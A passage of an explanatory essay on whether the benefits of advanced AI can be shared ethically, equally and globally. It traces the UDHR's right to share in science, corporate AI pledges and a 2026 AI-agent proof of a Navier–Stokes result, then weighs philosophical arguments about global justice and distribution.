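# An ethical, equal and global civilisation as a goal for advanced technology: who would benefit, and who would decide

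## The goal and the questions it leaves open

Many people hope that advanced technology will create an ethical, equal and global civilisation, in which people in every country share the benefits of machines. In recent years they have placed this hope mainly in artificial intelligence (AI), especially in large numbers of AI systems working together. If such systems can do much of the world's research and labour cheaply, there might be enough medicine, teaching and income for everyone. The main objection is that a few companies or governments could own the systems, which would enable them to rule everyone while also providing for them.

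### History of the hope

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in December 1948, gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". President Franklin Roosevelt had already listed the enjoyment of the fruits of scientific progress among the basic things people expect of a democracy in January 1941.

The drafters argued over the wording, and the argument continues. *The Dawning of a Right* (Mancisidor, 2021) traces it through the drafts. John Humphrey, the Canadian jurist who wrote the earliest one, gave people a share in the benefits of science. The Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, persuaded the others to widen this to a share in scientific advancement itself. Cuba objected that not everyone has the talent to take part in science, and asked for the word "benefits" back. René Cassin, the French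 jurist who had reworked Humphrey's text, agreed that people could not all play an equal part in scientific progress, but said that all of them should benefit from it. The final version kept both phrases, so it can be read as promising both that everyone will receive something and that everyone may take part. Mancisidor defends this broader reading, partly because the French and Spanish texts, which are equally valid, use verbs that mean "participate". He argues that the right includes taking part in science policy.

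The Soviet delegation also wanted the article to say that science should serve progress, democracy, and international peace and cooperation. Delegates voted on each aim separately and rejected them all. Eleanor Roosevelt, for the United States, feared "a pretext for the enslavement of science", and the British pointed out that governments did not agree on what democracy was. Roosevelt's fear was reasonable, given that the Soviet Union was proposing the amendment. But with the aims rejected, the article gave everyone a right to share in science without saying what science should serve.

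Another group of writers expected the sharing to come from communication itself. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen traces their idea to the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who in the nineteenth century described society as an organism whose parts increasingly depend on one another. In 1935 the Belgian documentalist Paul Otlet imagined a machine that would record everything in the universe and let anyone consult it from an armchair. H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, "a complete planetary memory" open to every individual, and thought it would lead to world peace. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin foresaw a single layer of thought around the earth, the "noosphere". In the 1980s the British physicist Peter Russell gave the idea its present name, the global brain.

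The internet gave this hope a practical form. Its plainest statement may be Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, a page of questions and answers from around 2000. It predicts that the network of people and computers will give everyone access to all human knowledge, make opportunities more equal, create wealth and reduce conflict. It answers the worry that the poor will be excluded by saying that the rich and well educated will join first and the others "a little later", since internet connections cost less than roads or running water and keep getting cheaper. It also says that everyone who takes part will control the network, in the way that all consumers together control a market. The comparison weakens that answer, because people with more money have more influence over what a market supplies, and the FAQ itself lists inequality among the side effects of markets that regulation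 has to correct.

*Why the Global Brain needs a Therapist*, an essay by Rick Searle on the blog Utopia or Dystopia, argues that the users of the actual network are rival states, companies, criminal groups and charities with no common purpose. It adds that information has no effect until an institution acts on it. Sensors in a city are useful because a city government can respond to them, but the planet has no comparable institution. Heylighen records an older suspicion that describing society as one body serves those already in charge. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa is said to have calmed the plebeians by telling them that the hands should not rebel against the other organs.

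AI researchers turned the hope into a rule of conduct in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The list of 23 principles grew out of a conference, and some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed it. Under the shared-benefit principle, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Under others, prosperity should be broadly shared, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) should be developed only for the good of all humanity "rather than one state or organization". Another principle is that those who control highly advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes on which a healthy society depends.

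*AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collects reactions to the shared-benefit principle. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene took it as an advance message to whoever gets the technology first: "It's not yours." John Havens, who directed an engineering association's initiative on AI ethics, wanted it to apply regardless of national wealth, so that people would benefit whatever they could afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin warned that a rule about benefiting as many people as possible could permit severe harm to a few if enough others gained.

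The companies building AI have made the promise too. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit laboratory that would benefit "humanity as a whole" and share any patents with the world. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". In its later Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that "unduly concentrate power". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has since restructured, and a non-profit foundation now controls a for-profit company that OpenAI says has the same mission. Microsoft owns 27% of the company. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine annual tax filings, though OpenAI says that only the wording changed.

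The word "evenly" did change. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out the company's current plan to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI and to spread benefits "as widely as possible". They say everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the resulting prosperity, which is a weaker promise than an even distribution. They also want power spread widely rather than held by a few companies, governments or individuals. Yet OpenAI says in its statement of principles that it may at times have to give up some empowerment for resilience. It promises to be open about such changes of principle, but this doesn't commit it to seeking anyone's permission.

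Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity, which economists call a general-purpose technology because people use it across the whole economy and it leads to further inventions. The comparison is apt, but it also implies that AI's benefits may be spread unevenly, as Altman and Pachocki concede many of electricity's were.

Pope Leo XIV also addressed the subject, devoting his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

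### Three meanings of collective AI intelligence

Collective AI intelligence is what many AI systems achieve together by dividing work or sharing what they have learned, whoever owns them. This definition covers arrangements that differ in who owns and controls the systems. The systems might be independent units, each with its own owner and experience, that pass on what they learn, so that a skill one machine acquires in one town soon spreads to machines everywhere. The global brain is a looser arrangement that includes people as well as machines, and Heylighen insists that no individual, organisation or machine is in charge of it. The systems might also be thousands of copies working for one company, which is the arrangement that produced the most famous result so far.

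The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know since the 1930s whether a flow that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a million dollars for each solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presented a proof that a flow can do this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

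About 10,000 AI agents found the proof. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction, but OpenAI's staff did steer these agents. On 1 September they launched groups of agents at all the open Millennium problems, and gave different groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes question, so that some tried to prove what others tried to disprove. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. In response, the staff moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the new solution to work from, and used another AI tool to pool each group's best ideas and feed them back. The answer came 88 hours after the first launch. Translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's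 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* therefore describes the agents as both autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this work in the same way in September 2026, because the agents ran on an unreleased internal model that outsiders could not use at any price. It was one of the most capable models in existence at the time, and OpenAI rates it well above GPT‑6 Astra, which it also used for the Lean translation. Running the model 10,000 times over also takes an enormous amount of computing power, supplied chiefly by specialised chips in data centres. Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models produce text. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that this many tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT‑6 Astra. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens for the Navier–Stokes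 part would cost about $6.5 million. What OpenAI actually spent is unknown. A government or a rich university could afford sums like these.

The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes its trained parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the hardware can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Users still need compute, so a village school with a published model and one computer could not run 10,000 agents.

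In one sense nobody owned the result, since nobody owns a theorem. OpenAI published the proof and the Lean version, and does not intend to claim the prize. But it kept control of the model, the compute, the choice of problem and the timing of the announcement.

Even the credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of the rival company Anthropic, had been working on a related problem. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes after it learned of the method they were using. Scientific American reported that OpenAI denies this. According to the magazine's summary of a statement by Buckmaster, he also alleges that the company offered him sole authorship of a paper acknowledging its model and wanted to leave Alpöge out. OpenAI agrees that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort, and it recognises their priority on the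 related problem. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If that happened, the two contributed to a collective intelligence without knowing it and without any say in how it was used.

### Four questions inside the goal

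The case shows why "shared by all" is too vague to argue about. The phrase leaves open what would be shared, among whom, how equality would be measured, and who would decide.

People might share access to AI systems, income from them, capability (what a person can in fact do with the technology), or a say in how others build and run it. The sources of the hope do not keep these separate. A personal AGI for everyone is a promise of access. Asilomar's shared prosperity is about income, though its word "empower" suggests capability. Chang's amendment of 1948 comes closest to a say. A person can have one without another. A free account does little for someone without reliable electricity, and a monthly payment from an AI company's profits would give the recipient no more influence over the company.

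Another question is who should be included. Benefiting "as many people as possible" allows leaving out whoever is hardest to reach, while benefiting "all of humanity" does not. Benefits can also be shared equally without being shared globally. For example, a country could tax its AI companies and divide the money equally among its citizens, while foreigners got nothing.

The measure matters because benefit to all is an easy standard to meet. Suppose AI raises a richer person's income by $1,000 and a poorer person's by $1. Both benefit, but the gap between them grows by $999. Whether this is a success depends on whether the goal is to ensure everyone has enough, to raise the incomes of the worst off, or to narrow the gap. Words like "broadly" and "widely" leave it unclear which of these is meant.

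The last question is who decides. Greene's "It's not yours" implies that the technology belongs to somebody other than its first owner, but leaves open who that is and who gets to announce it. An owner who gives generously can usually also stop giving, so a scheme can do well on the other three questions and still leave everyone dependent on a few people's goodwill.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

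Moral arguments can help answer who has a claim and which measure of equality is right, but they cannot show that anyone will honour the claim. Surveys can help with some of these questions by recording what people want, although answers change with the wording and a majority can want something unjust.

We have only models and arguments about the future. An economic model starts from assumptions, such as that machines can do nearly all work, and derives what happens to wages and profits. It is mostly useful for showing which assumption leads to the harm, but it can't establish whether that assumption is true. Arguments about power describe ways that control of AI could become control of people. They can show that one of these is plausible, but estimates of its likelihood remain judgements because nobody has yet observed a society in which AI does most of the work.

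Evidence about the present is firmer but narrower. Counts of users, chips and data centres show who has AI now, but they go out of date within months and do not show whether access benefits anyone. Randomised trials test this by giving AI to some people, chosen at random, and comparing their results with those of people who did not get it. But a trial covers one tool, one group and a few weeks or months, and its results may not hold if everyone has the tool. For example, a job applicant may gain an advantage from being the only one with AI help, then lose it once all the applicants have the same help.

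Earlier attempts to share a technology or its profits show how institutions behave when money is at stake, though AI may not be similar enough for the comparison to hold. Recent decisions to release, restrict or withdraw AI models are the most direct evidence of who decides, but there have been few of them, and the people who made them could decide differently next year.

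## Moral arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. Doctors at the time could offer little except caesareans, which were often fatal, or attempts to break the mother's pubic bone. The forceps worked far better. The family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business, hiding them in bags and under drapes. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar instrument he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were standard practice. In 1813 a visitor to the Chamberlens' old house in Essex found three of the original pairs under the floorboards.

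Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern seat belt in 1959, and it halved the rate of injury in car accidents. After some internal discussion, Volvo filed an open patent, which let other manufacturers use the design without paying. The seat belt has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), who work at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, tell both stories in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* to show how much depends on what owners do with an invention. Their paper is the fullest defence of the view that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. The comparison is a little unfair to the Chamberlens, because their business depended on the forceps, while Volvo made its money from selling cars and gave away one component. An AI company whose main product is its model is closer to the Chamberlens'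 position. Sharing the seat belt did a lot of good, but that doesn't show that such a company could afford to share its model.

### What the claim includes

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider advanced technologies common property only in the sense that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention ...". They count a technology as advanced if it has profound effects on many aspects of life and could create enormous value, depending on how people distribute and use it. Electricity qualifies, and they expect advanced AI to qualify too, but they accept that the claim might not apply directly to AI if AI turns out to matter less than they expect.

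Material benefit means goods, services or income that a person receives. An opportunity does not count if it depends on something the person lacks, such as an internet connection, which about two billion people do not have. The benefit can be indirect, for example if a government uses AI to run better clinics or a fund pays out part of an AI company's profits.

The claim to benefit does not entitle people to equal shares, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow that inventors and other large contributors may deserve more. It also does not give people a say in how companies or states run the technology. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably have that right, but they treat it as a separate matter. They also accept that other considerations may outweigh the claim in a particular case.

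They offer five arguments for it, and don't pretend that any one of them is enough.

### Human rights

The first argument starts from everyone's right to adequate nutrition, health, education and shelter. Others have some duty to help people who lack these things. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave out the more ambitious rights in international law, such as paid holidays. Sometimes a technology, such as a medicine during an epidemic or a phone network after a natural disaster, is the only way to secure one of these basic rights. Most people accept that the need then overrides the owner's exclusive control. It follows that people in such need have a claim on the technology.

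Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI rarely meets this condition at present, so they loosen it to require only that a technology be the best feasible means of securing the right. They point out that foreign aid comes with conditions and institutional reform can take decades, whereas mobile phones have supported livelihoods, schooling and public health in poor countries without the same obstacles. Much of the argument depends on this step. Phones are the main evidence for it, but AI might do less for a poor family than the same money spent on a nurse.

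A claim to benefit also raises the question of who has to provide the help. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 placed the duty mainly on states, so a company might argue that it owes nothing more once it has paid its taxes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that when a state fails, the duty passes to whoever has the most capacity to help, which may be the people who control the technology. On another view of rights, everyone has had the duty from the start.

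Both answers show that companies can have duties. But on the second, the duty is what philosophers call imperfect, meaning that a company must do its fair share but may choose how and, to some extent, whom to help. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone has a claim to benefit, because if a company may choose to help Kenya, it is unclear what a family in Laos can demand from it.

This argument applies to people only while they lack the essentials. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this but add that the threshold for having enough can rise, because what counts as a minimally decent life depends on the technology of the time. If AI makes much better medicine cheap, for example, people may come to have a right to it.

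### Beneficence

Beneficence is the moral requirement to do good for others. Its most demanding version is act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must always do whatever leads to the best overall result. Under this theory, if distributing a technology widely would do the most good, its owners must do so. But many people reject the theory because it requires so much of individuals and permits sacrificing some people for the greater benefit of others.

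Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely on a weaker principle that people of many moral outlooks accept. If someone can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, they ought to do it. Developers of advanced technology are often in this position, so it would be wrong for them not to share the benefits. The principle covers every kind of benefit and still applies when people have enough, although help matters more to those in need.

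An obvious objection is that advanced AI is enormously expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that cost should be measured against the gains, and that it is fairly small next to the benefits for billions of people. But by that measure, giving away most of an ordinary salary would also be a small cost, because it is small next to the lives saved. The modest principle therefore becomes nearly as demanding as the consequentialism it was supposed to replace. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers think absolute cost matters, and say that this view needs more scrutiny.

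A better reply would separate the cost of building a technology from the cost of sharing it. Sharing a published design like the seat belt costs almost nothing, but every use of AI costs something because it takes computing power.

The weaker principle also does not guarantee that everyone benefits. Suppose a company can bring AI tutoring to a city for $1 a child and to a remote valley for $1,000 a child. Under beneficence, the company should start with the city, and perhaps never reach the valley if there is always another city to serve. It would do a great deal of good, but the children in the valley would get no tutoring from it.

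### The luck of birth

Children born in sub-Saharan Africa are, through no fault of their own, fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than children born in high-income countries. In a country where output per person is below $1,000 a year, almost nobody can reach the average income of a rich country, however hard they work.

The argument from luck rests on luck egalitarianism, the principle that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. On this view, fortunate people have a responsibility to make things fairer. Access to technologies like electricity has strongly influenced which countries became rich, so sharing the next such technology is one of the best ways to meet that responsibility.

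A sceptic might ask why poor people should have a claim to technology in particular, when rich countries could reduce unequal life chances by sending money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that rich countries could do this, but aren't doing it on anything like the necessary scale. When others fail to do their part, those who control a powerful technology have more reason to use it. The answer is sensible, but it makes the claim to technology a substitute for a claim to something else.

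Others accept that the lottery of birth is unfair but deny that anyone has to correct it, perhaps because they think duties arise only from wronging someone or from shared institutions. A libertarian book review in the Mises Review uses the global version of the argument to cast doubt on luck egalitarianism altogether. It argues that the worst-off Americans are far better off than most people elsewhere, so correcting for luck worldwide would have drastic consequences for everyone in prosperous countries, including the worst-off. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that defenders may simply "dig in and hold the line", since fairness matters a great deal in ordinary moral life. They add that other grounds of justice can support the same conclusion.

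This argument doesn't give everyone a claim to benefit, although Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe it as global and uncapped. It continues to apply above the poverty line for as long as unchosen inequality remains, but a Swiss heir has no claim under it because she is not worse off than others through bad luck. If a technology made her and a farmer in Malawi richer by the same amount, their prospects would still be unequal because of luck, so the argument supports giving more to the farmer.

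### The shared stock of knowledge

Every AI model builds on earlier work. The computers that run it use a system of logic that George Boole developed in the nineteenth century, and researchers trained at public expense write the software. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge and base two arguments on it.

One argument that everyone has a claim to benefit is based on past scientific work. Scientists take part in a practice that has lasted for generations and whose purpose is to improve human life. The practice depends on a norm that people who draw on the common pool of knowledge should add to it. They usually do so by publishing results, but publishing may be too dangerous when others could use the results to cause harm, and it may not be enough even when it is safe. In those cases, developers can return the benefit through useful products or by funding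 education and health.

The other argument concerns the contributions of people alive now. Miners dig the minerals for chips, teachers train the workforce, and taxpayers fund the roads and power grids. Writers have supplied much of the text that language models learn from. Everyone who contributes to an effort should benefit from it. Since nobody can trace all these contributions, the practical course is to make sure everyone benefits.

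The American philosopher Robert Nozick attacked the principle behind both arguments decades before anyone applied it to AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that some of your neighbours start a public address system for entertainment and assign each adult a day to run it. You have sometimes enjoyed the music, and now your turn comes. Nozick thinks you don't have to take it, because you never agreed to the scheme and might prefer to have neither the music nor the work. Similarly, he argues that people may not throw books into your house and then demand payment. We all benefit from language and institutions that forgotten people created, but in his view this does not leave us with a "general floating debt" that present society can collect.

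Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that an AI company, unlike a person who happens to overhear music, deliberately gathers public knowledge on an industrial scale to make money from it. This answers the example of the books well. They also point out that Nozick argued against forcing people to repay, and that a company could still have a moral duty to repay.

It is a weaker answer to the point about forgotten people. Boole did the work on logic, and it is not obvious why a debt to him should pass to everyone now alive. The argument from present contributions avoids that difficulty, but it must explain why contributors are owed more when most have already been paid. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments were fair. Their doubt is reasonable for many miners, but less so for a well-paid electrician in Oslo.

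Even this argument may not cover everyone, because young children and people on remote islands have contributed little or nothing to AI. For islanders, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue partly that contributors cannot be sorted from non-contributors. For children, they suggest investing in the health of the whole system of knowledge. They also mention an older idea, held by Thomas Paine, that humanity owns the earth in common, so anyone who uses its resources owes the rest a return. That would cover everyone, but it is a separate and more controversial premise. The claim from contribution does not end when people have enough, although it is presumably small for someone who contributed little.

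### Unjust global institutions

The last argument starts from the premise that a society's institutions are subject to standards of justice because people depend on one another through them, they impose rules by force, and nobody can easily escape their effects. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy now has all these features, because trade links almost everyone, treaties and sanctions enforce its rules, and those rules help determine who prospers.

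They also argue that the present system fails almost any standard of justice. Some 650 million people go hungry and 150 million children are stunted. Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries while destabilising poorer economies. Political elites can take and sell a country's natural resources with international approval. Everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares some responsibility for putting it right. Technology companies have benefited from this system and are unusually able to improve matters, so they should use their products to do so.

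This argument most strongly supports the claims of people whom the rules have harmed. Whether it ever stops applying depends on what justice requires. If justice requires only that everyone has enough, the argument stops applying once everyone does, like the argument from human rights. If justice requires equal opportunities for people everywhere, the argument applies for much longer. If justice requires no distributive standard beyond the state, the argument fails.

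### Whether justice stops at the border

Liberals generally think institutions should treat people impartially, yet liberal states spend most of their money on their own citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* describes two responses to this apparent contradiction. Some philosophers say impartiality applies only within a nation. Others say the contradiction is real, and that liberals must stop letting an arbitrary fact like citizenship affect how they treat people.

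The American philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), defends the first view. He accepts that nobody deserves to have been born into one society instead of another, but he argues that an undeserved inequality is not automatically an injustice. In his view, a sovereign state puts its citizens "into a relation that they do not have with the rest of humanity". It forces them to obey its rules and makes them jointly responsible for those rules, so they can demand that it justify the inequalities the rules produce. Foreigners cannot demand this, although we still owe them minimal concern when starvation or an easily preventable disease threatens their lives. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that defenders of such views compare citizenship to family ties, which also create duties that we don't have to everyone.

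On Nagel's view, the citizens of a country with a successful AI company could object if the country's laws let the owners keep nearly all the gains. People abroad could not make the same objection, but they could ask for help against famine or malaria, and perhaps for AI if it was the best way to provide that help.

Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes, records a good objection to the view that people are entitled to equal treatment because they share responsibility for their laws. People under a dictator have much less of this responsibility than the citizens of a democracy, so they seem to be less entitled to equal treatment. That would be perverse, since they have more to complain about.

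The political philosopher John Rawls reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argues that well-ordered societies have a duty to assist "burdened" ones, which lack the political traditions, skills, know-how or resources, including technology, to govern themselves well. That duty could include sharing AI. It ends once a society can run its own affairs decently, even if others remain much richer.

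Rawls supports the cut-off with an example, which the Mises Review quotes. Two countries start with about the same wealth. One industrialises, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely way of life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax the first for the benefit of the second, since both peoples were free to choose. The libertarian reviewer asks why the same reasoning does not apply within a country, where Rawls would tax a hard-working person for the benefit of someone who is not. The example also ignores children born in the pastoral country decades later, who had no part in the decision.

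The German philosopher Thomas Pogge had already replied to an earlier version of the theory, which Rawls gave as a lecture in 1993. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994), he accepts that there should be borders but asks why they should matter so much to people's prospects. Rawls had compared national borders to those between American states. Pogge points out that being born in Kansas rather than Iowa hardly matters, while being born in Mexico rather than the United States matters enormously, and concludes that Americans owe Mexicans a justification that Kansans do not owe Iowans.

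Pogge proposes a global resources tax as a modest first step. Each country would keep full control of its oil and minerals but pay a tax on what it extracted, and the proceeds would go towards education, health care and jobs for the world's poor. Poor countries would receive the money by right, without having to do favours for a donor. He compares humanity's share to a minority holding in a company, which brings "no control but a share of the material benefits". An international group of economists and lawyers would write the rules for spending the money. The people receiving it would have no direct say in those rules, so they would benefit from the scheme without directly controlling it.

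The tax would probably raise little from AI, because most of a model's value does not come from its raw materials. The reasoning behind the tax applies to AI more easily. If the owners of an oil field have to justify their exclusive ownership to people in other countries, the owners of a frontier model may have to do the same.

Charles Beitz and Simon Caney go further, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, and think that the standards Rawls set for a single society should apply to the whole world. Those standards include fair equality of opportunity, and they permit economic inequality only where it benefits the worst off. In *"Assisting" the Global Poor*, Pogge (2004) objects to Rawls calling the duty one of "assistance". He says that discussing obligations to the distant poor mainly in terms of donations and assistance is a serious error that has greatly harmed them. The language of assistance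 implies that rich countries are bystanders, when they have written many of the rules.

The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests, at least for now. According to *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?*, many of Rawls's critics agree that even his limited duty would end much of global poverty if rich countries carried it out. *Global Justice without End?* takes a middle position, arguing that Rawls was right to want a cut-off but set it too low, and that it should guarantee an adequate standard of living instead of bare subsistence. The disagreement would matter much more if AI ended severe poverty but left some countries a hundred times richer than others. Beitz and Caney would consider that gap unjust in itself, while Nagel and Rawls would not.

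Pogge has the stronger argument about borders as they are today. Nagel may be right that compatriots have special duties to one another, but that doesn't show that we owe everyone else only rescue. The dispute is still far from settled, and a claim that depends on Beitz or Caney being right will not persuade people who side with Rawls.

### What inventors may keep

Nozick starts with what owners may keep, whereas the arguments so far start with what outsiders can demand. On his theory, people may keep what they acquired fairly, provided taking it did not make others worse off than if it had stayed available to everyone. Someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. But Nozick lets a medical researcher who invents a drug using common chemicals refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because without him the patients would have had no drug.

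The Chamberlens could have used the same defence, because no mother was worse off than if they had never developed the forceps. Nozick does limit inventors' rights: anyone who makes the same discovery independently should be free to use and sell it, and patents should expire after roughly the time others would have needed to make the discovery themselves. So the Chamberlens could not have stopped Palfijn, but they could have kept their secret even as women died for lack of it. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory.

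The theory gives owners of AI nearly as much freedom. Under it, workers who lose their jobs to AI would not be owed compensation, because Nozick says explicitly that harming a seller by competing with him does not count as the kind of harm that requires it. An AI company would have more trouble if it bought up almost all of something that others needed and could not replace, such as the world's supply of advanced chips, because that would be closer to the case of the water hole.

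Nozick himself asks why someone whose labour improves a thing should own all of it, and not just the value that their labour added. He says that nobody has devised a workable scheme for separating the two. The lack of such a scheme seems at least as good a reason to give other contributors a share as to let an AI company keep everything. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make the related point that exclusive ownership imposes a duty on everyone else to leave the thing alone, and it is hard to explain how one person's work can create that duty, especially when many people helped.

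In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge argues that free-market property rules are as much a human choice as the alternatives, and that they too make demands on people, usually on those who own little. He is answering Nozick, who writes as if free-market rules were the natural starting point and any other rules took from people what was already theirs.

An inventor can instead argue from incentives, which requires no theory of natural ownership. Research is expensive and often fails. If companies expected to give their successes away, they would invest less, and there would be fewer inventions to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that developers should get a fair return, and they point out that the article of the Universal Declaration that gives everyone a share in science also protects the interests of authors. But they reject an exclusive right to the benefits.

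They are right that the incentive argument does not support such a right. It justifies only as much exclusivity as is needed to produce the invention, and that amount will differ between a seat belt and a frontier model. It also does not support secrecy like the Chamberlens'. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the design. If the family had been able and willing to accept that exchange, doctors elsewhere might have had forceps generations earlier. But the argument does count against any scheme that takes so much from AI companies that they stop developing useful things.

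### Whether the five arguments add up

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that their five arguments support the same conclusion and that the others cover the gaps in each one, though they don't think any single argument is decisive. This approach is reasonable as long as somebody checks that every person falls under at least one argument that works.

All five arguments support a claim to benefit for a farmer in Malawi who cannot afford a doctor. A schoolteacher in Portugal has her basic rights and was born luckier than most people, so her claim rests on beneficence and on her contribution to the common stock of knowledge. A Swiss heir's claim rests almost entirely on her contribution, since beneficence gives little reason to spend money on her, and that contribution may be no more than some taxes and a few photographs on the internet. The claim is therefore universal only if nearly everyone has contributed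 something for which they haven't already received a fair return. This is one of the hardest steps in the case to establish.

The arguments from rights, luck and unjust institutions start from different moral principles, but all depend on technology being an especially good way to improve poor people's lives. If cash or ordinary medicine would do more, all three are weaker. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it would be if each had its own evidence.

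The case for sharing the benefits with people who lack the essentials remains very strong, and even Nagel and Rawls would accept much of it. The case for sharing with people who have enough but are much poorer than others is good, though it depends on disputed views about justice beyond the state. People who are already well off plausibly have a claim to something, but probably not much. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that "something significant" is owed to all, which seems too strong for this last group.

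People may have a moral claim to benefit that no one is entitled to enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick recognised several layers of ethics in his later work but held that a society may compel people only to respect one another's rights. He could therefore have agreed that the Chamberlens behaved badly and still denied that anyone was entitled to make them share. If Nozick was right, people with a moral claim to benefit from AI would have to wait for its owners to honour that claim.

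The five arguments do little to change this. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh address them largely to "technologists", meaning anyone with authority over how a technology is designed, funded or used, and they leave the method of sharing open. They mention, but don't develop, the argument that wide access might prevent some people from imposing their will on others. Their employer would find the claim to benefit expensive to honour in full, and they state that their views are not necessarily the company's. Even so, an AI company could meet the claim without giving up any control. Meeting it would not answer Pogge's first complaint about the world order, that people in different countries do not have roughly equal chances to influence the decisions that shape their lives.

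## What equal, ethical and global can each require

An AI system that can design medicines can also design poisons. Only a few people, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from running such a system themselves, but anyone with access could use it to look for chemical weapons. Giving it to everyone on Earth would be equal and global, but few people would call it ethical. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a few designated users could run it and make the resulting medicines available to anyone who needs them. This would spread the material benefit but leave control with a few people.

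Seger and colleagues also point out that giving people more access to AI can conflict with giving them more say over it. If the public had a real say in governance and voted to restrict a dangerous model, people would have less access to it.

"Equal" can also conflict with "global". Some egalitarians object only to inequality between members of the same community. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), points out that the greatest inequalities are worldwide, so these egalitarians may favour less global redistribution than utilitarians, who seek only the greatest total benefit.

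### Comparing four outcomes

Suppose the world has two equally large groups of people and can respond to a powerful new technology in four ways. The weekly incomes per person used here are invented. If the owners keep nearly everything, one group gets $300 and the other, which has lost most of its work, gets $20. If the world taxes the owners, the groups get $220 and $60. If it divides everything equally, people work and invest much less, and everyone gets $70. If it gives up the technology, everyone gets $40.

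| Incomes | Total | Sum of natural logarithms | Lowest income | Gap | Who has at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 and 20 | 320 | 8.70 | 20 | 280 | One group |
| 220 and 60 | 280 | 9.49 | 60 | 160 | Both groups |
| 70 and 70 | 140 | 8.50 | 70 | 0 | Both groups |
| 40 and 40 | 80 | 7.38 | 40 | 0 | Neither group |

Anyone who wants only the largest total income will choose (300, 20), even though it leaves half the world poorer than it would have been without the technology.

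Priority is the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit compares this to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, on the priority view, helping a poor person is just as urgent whether or not anyone else is rich.

One way to put numbers on this is to value each income at its logarithm, so that an extra dollar for someone on 20 counts fifteen times as much as an extra dollar for someone on 300. The sum of these values is then highest at (220, 60). Equal sharing at (70, 70) does worse because each richer person loses 150 and each poorer person gains only 10. You would prefer it only if you thought a dollar gained by the poorer group mattered, on average, more than fifteen times as much as a dollar lost by the richer group. With logarithms it matters about twice as much. Parfit offers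 no formula and leaves the weight to our judgement.

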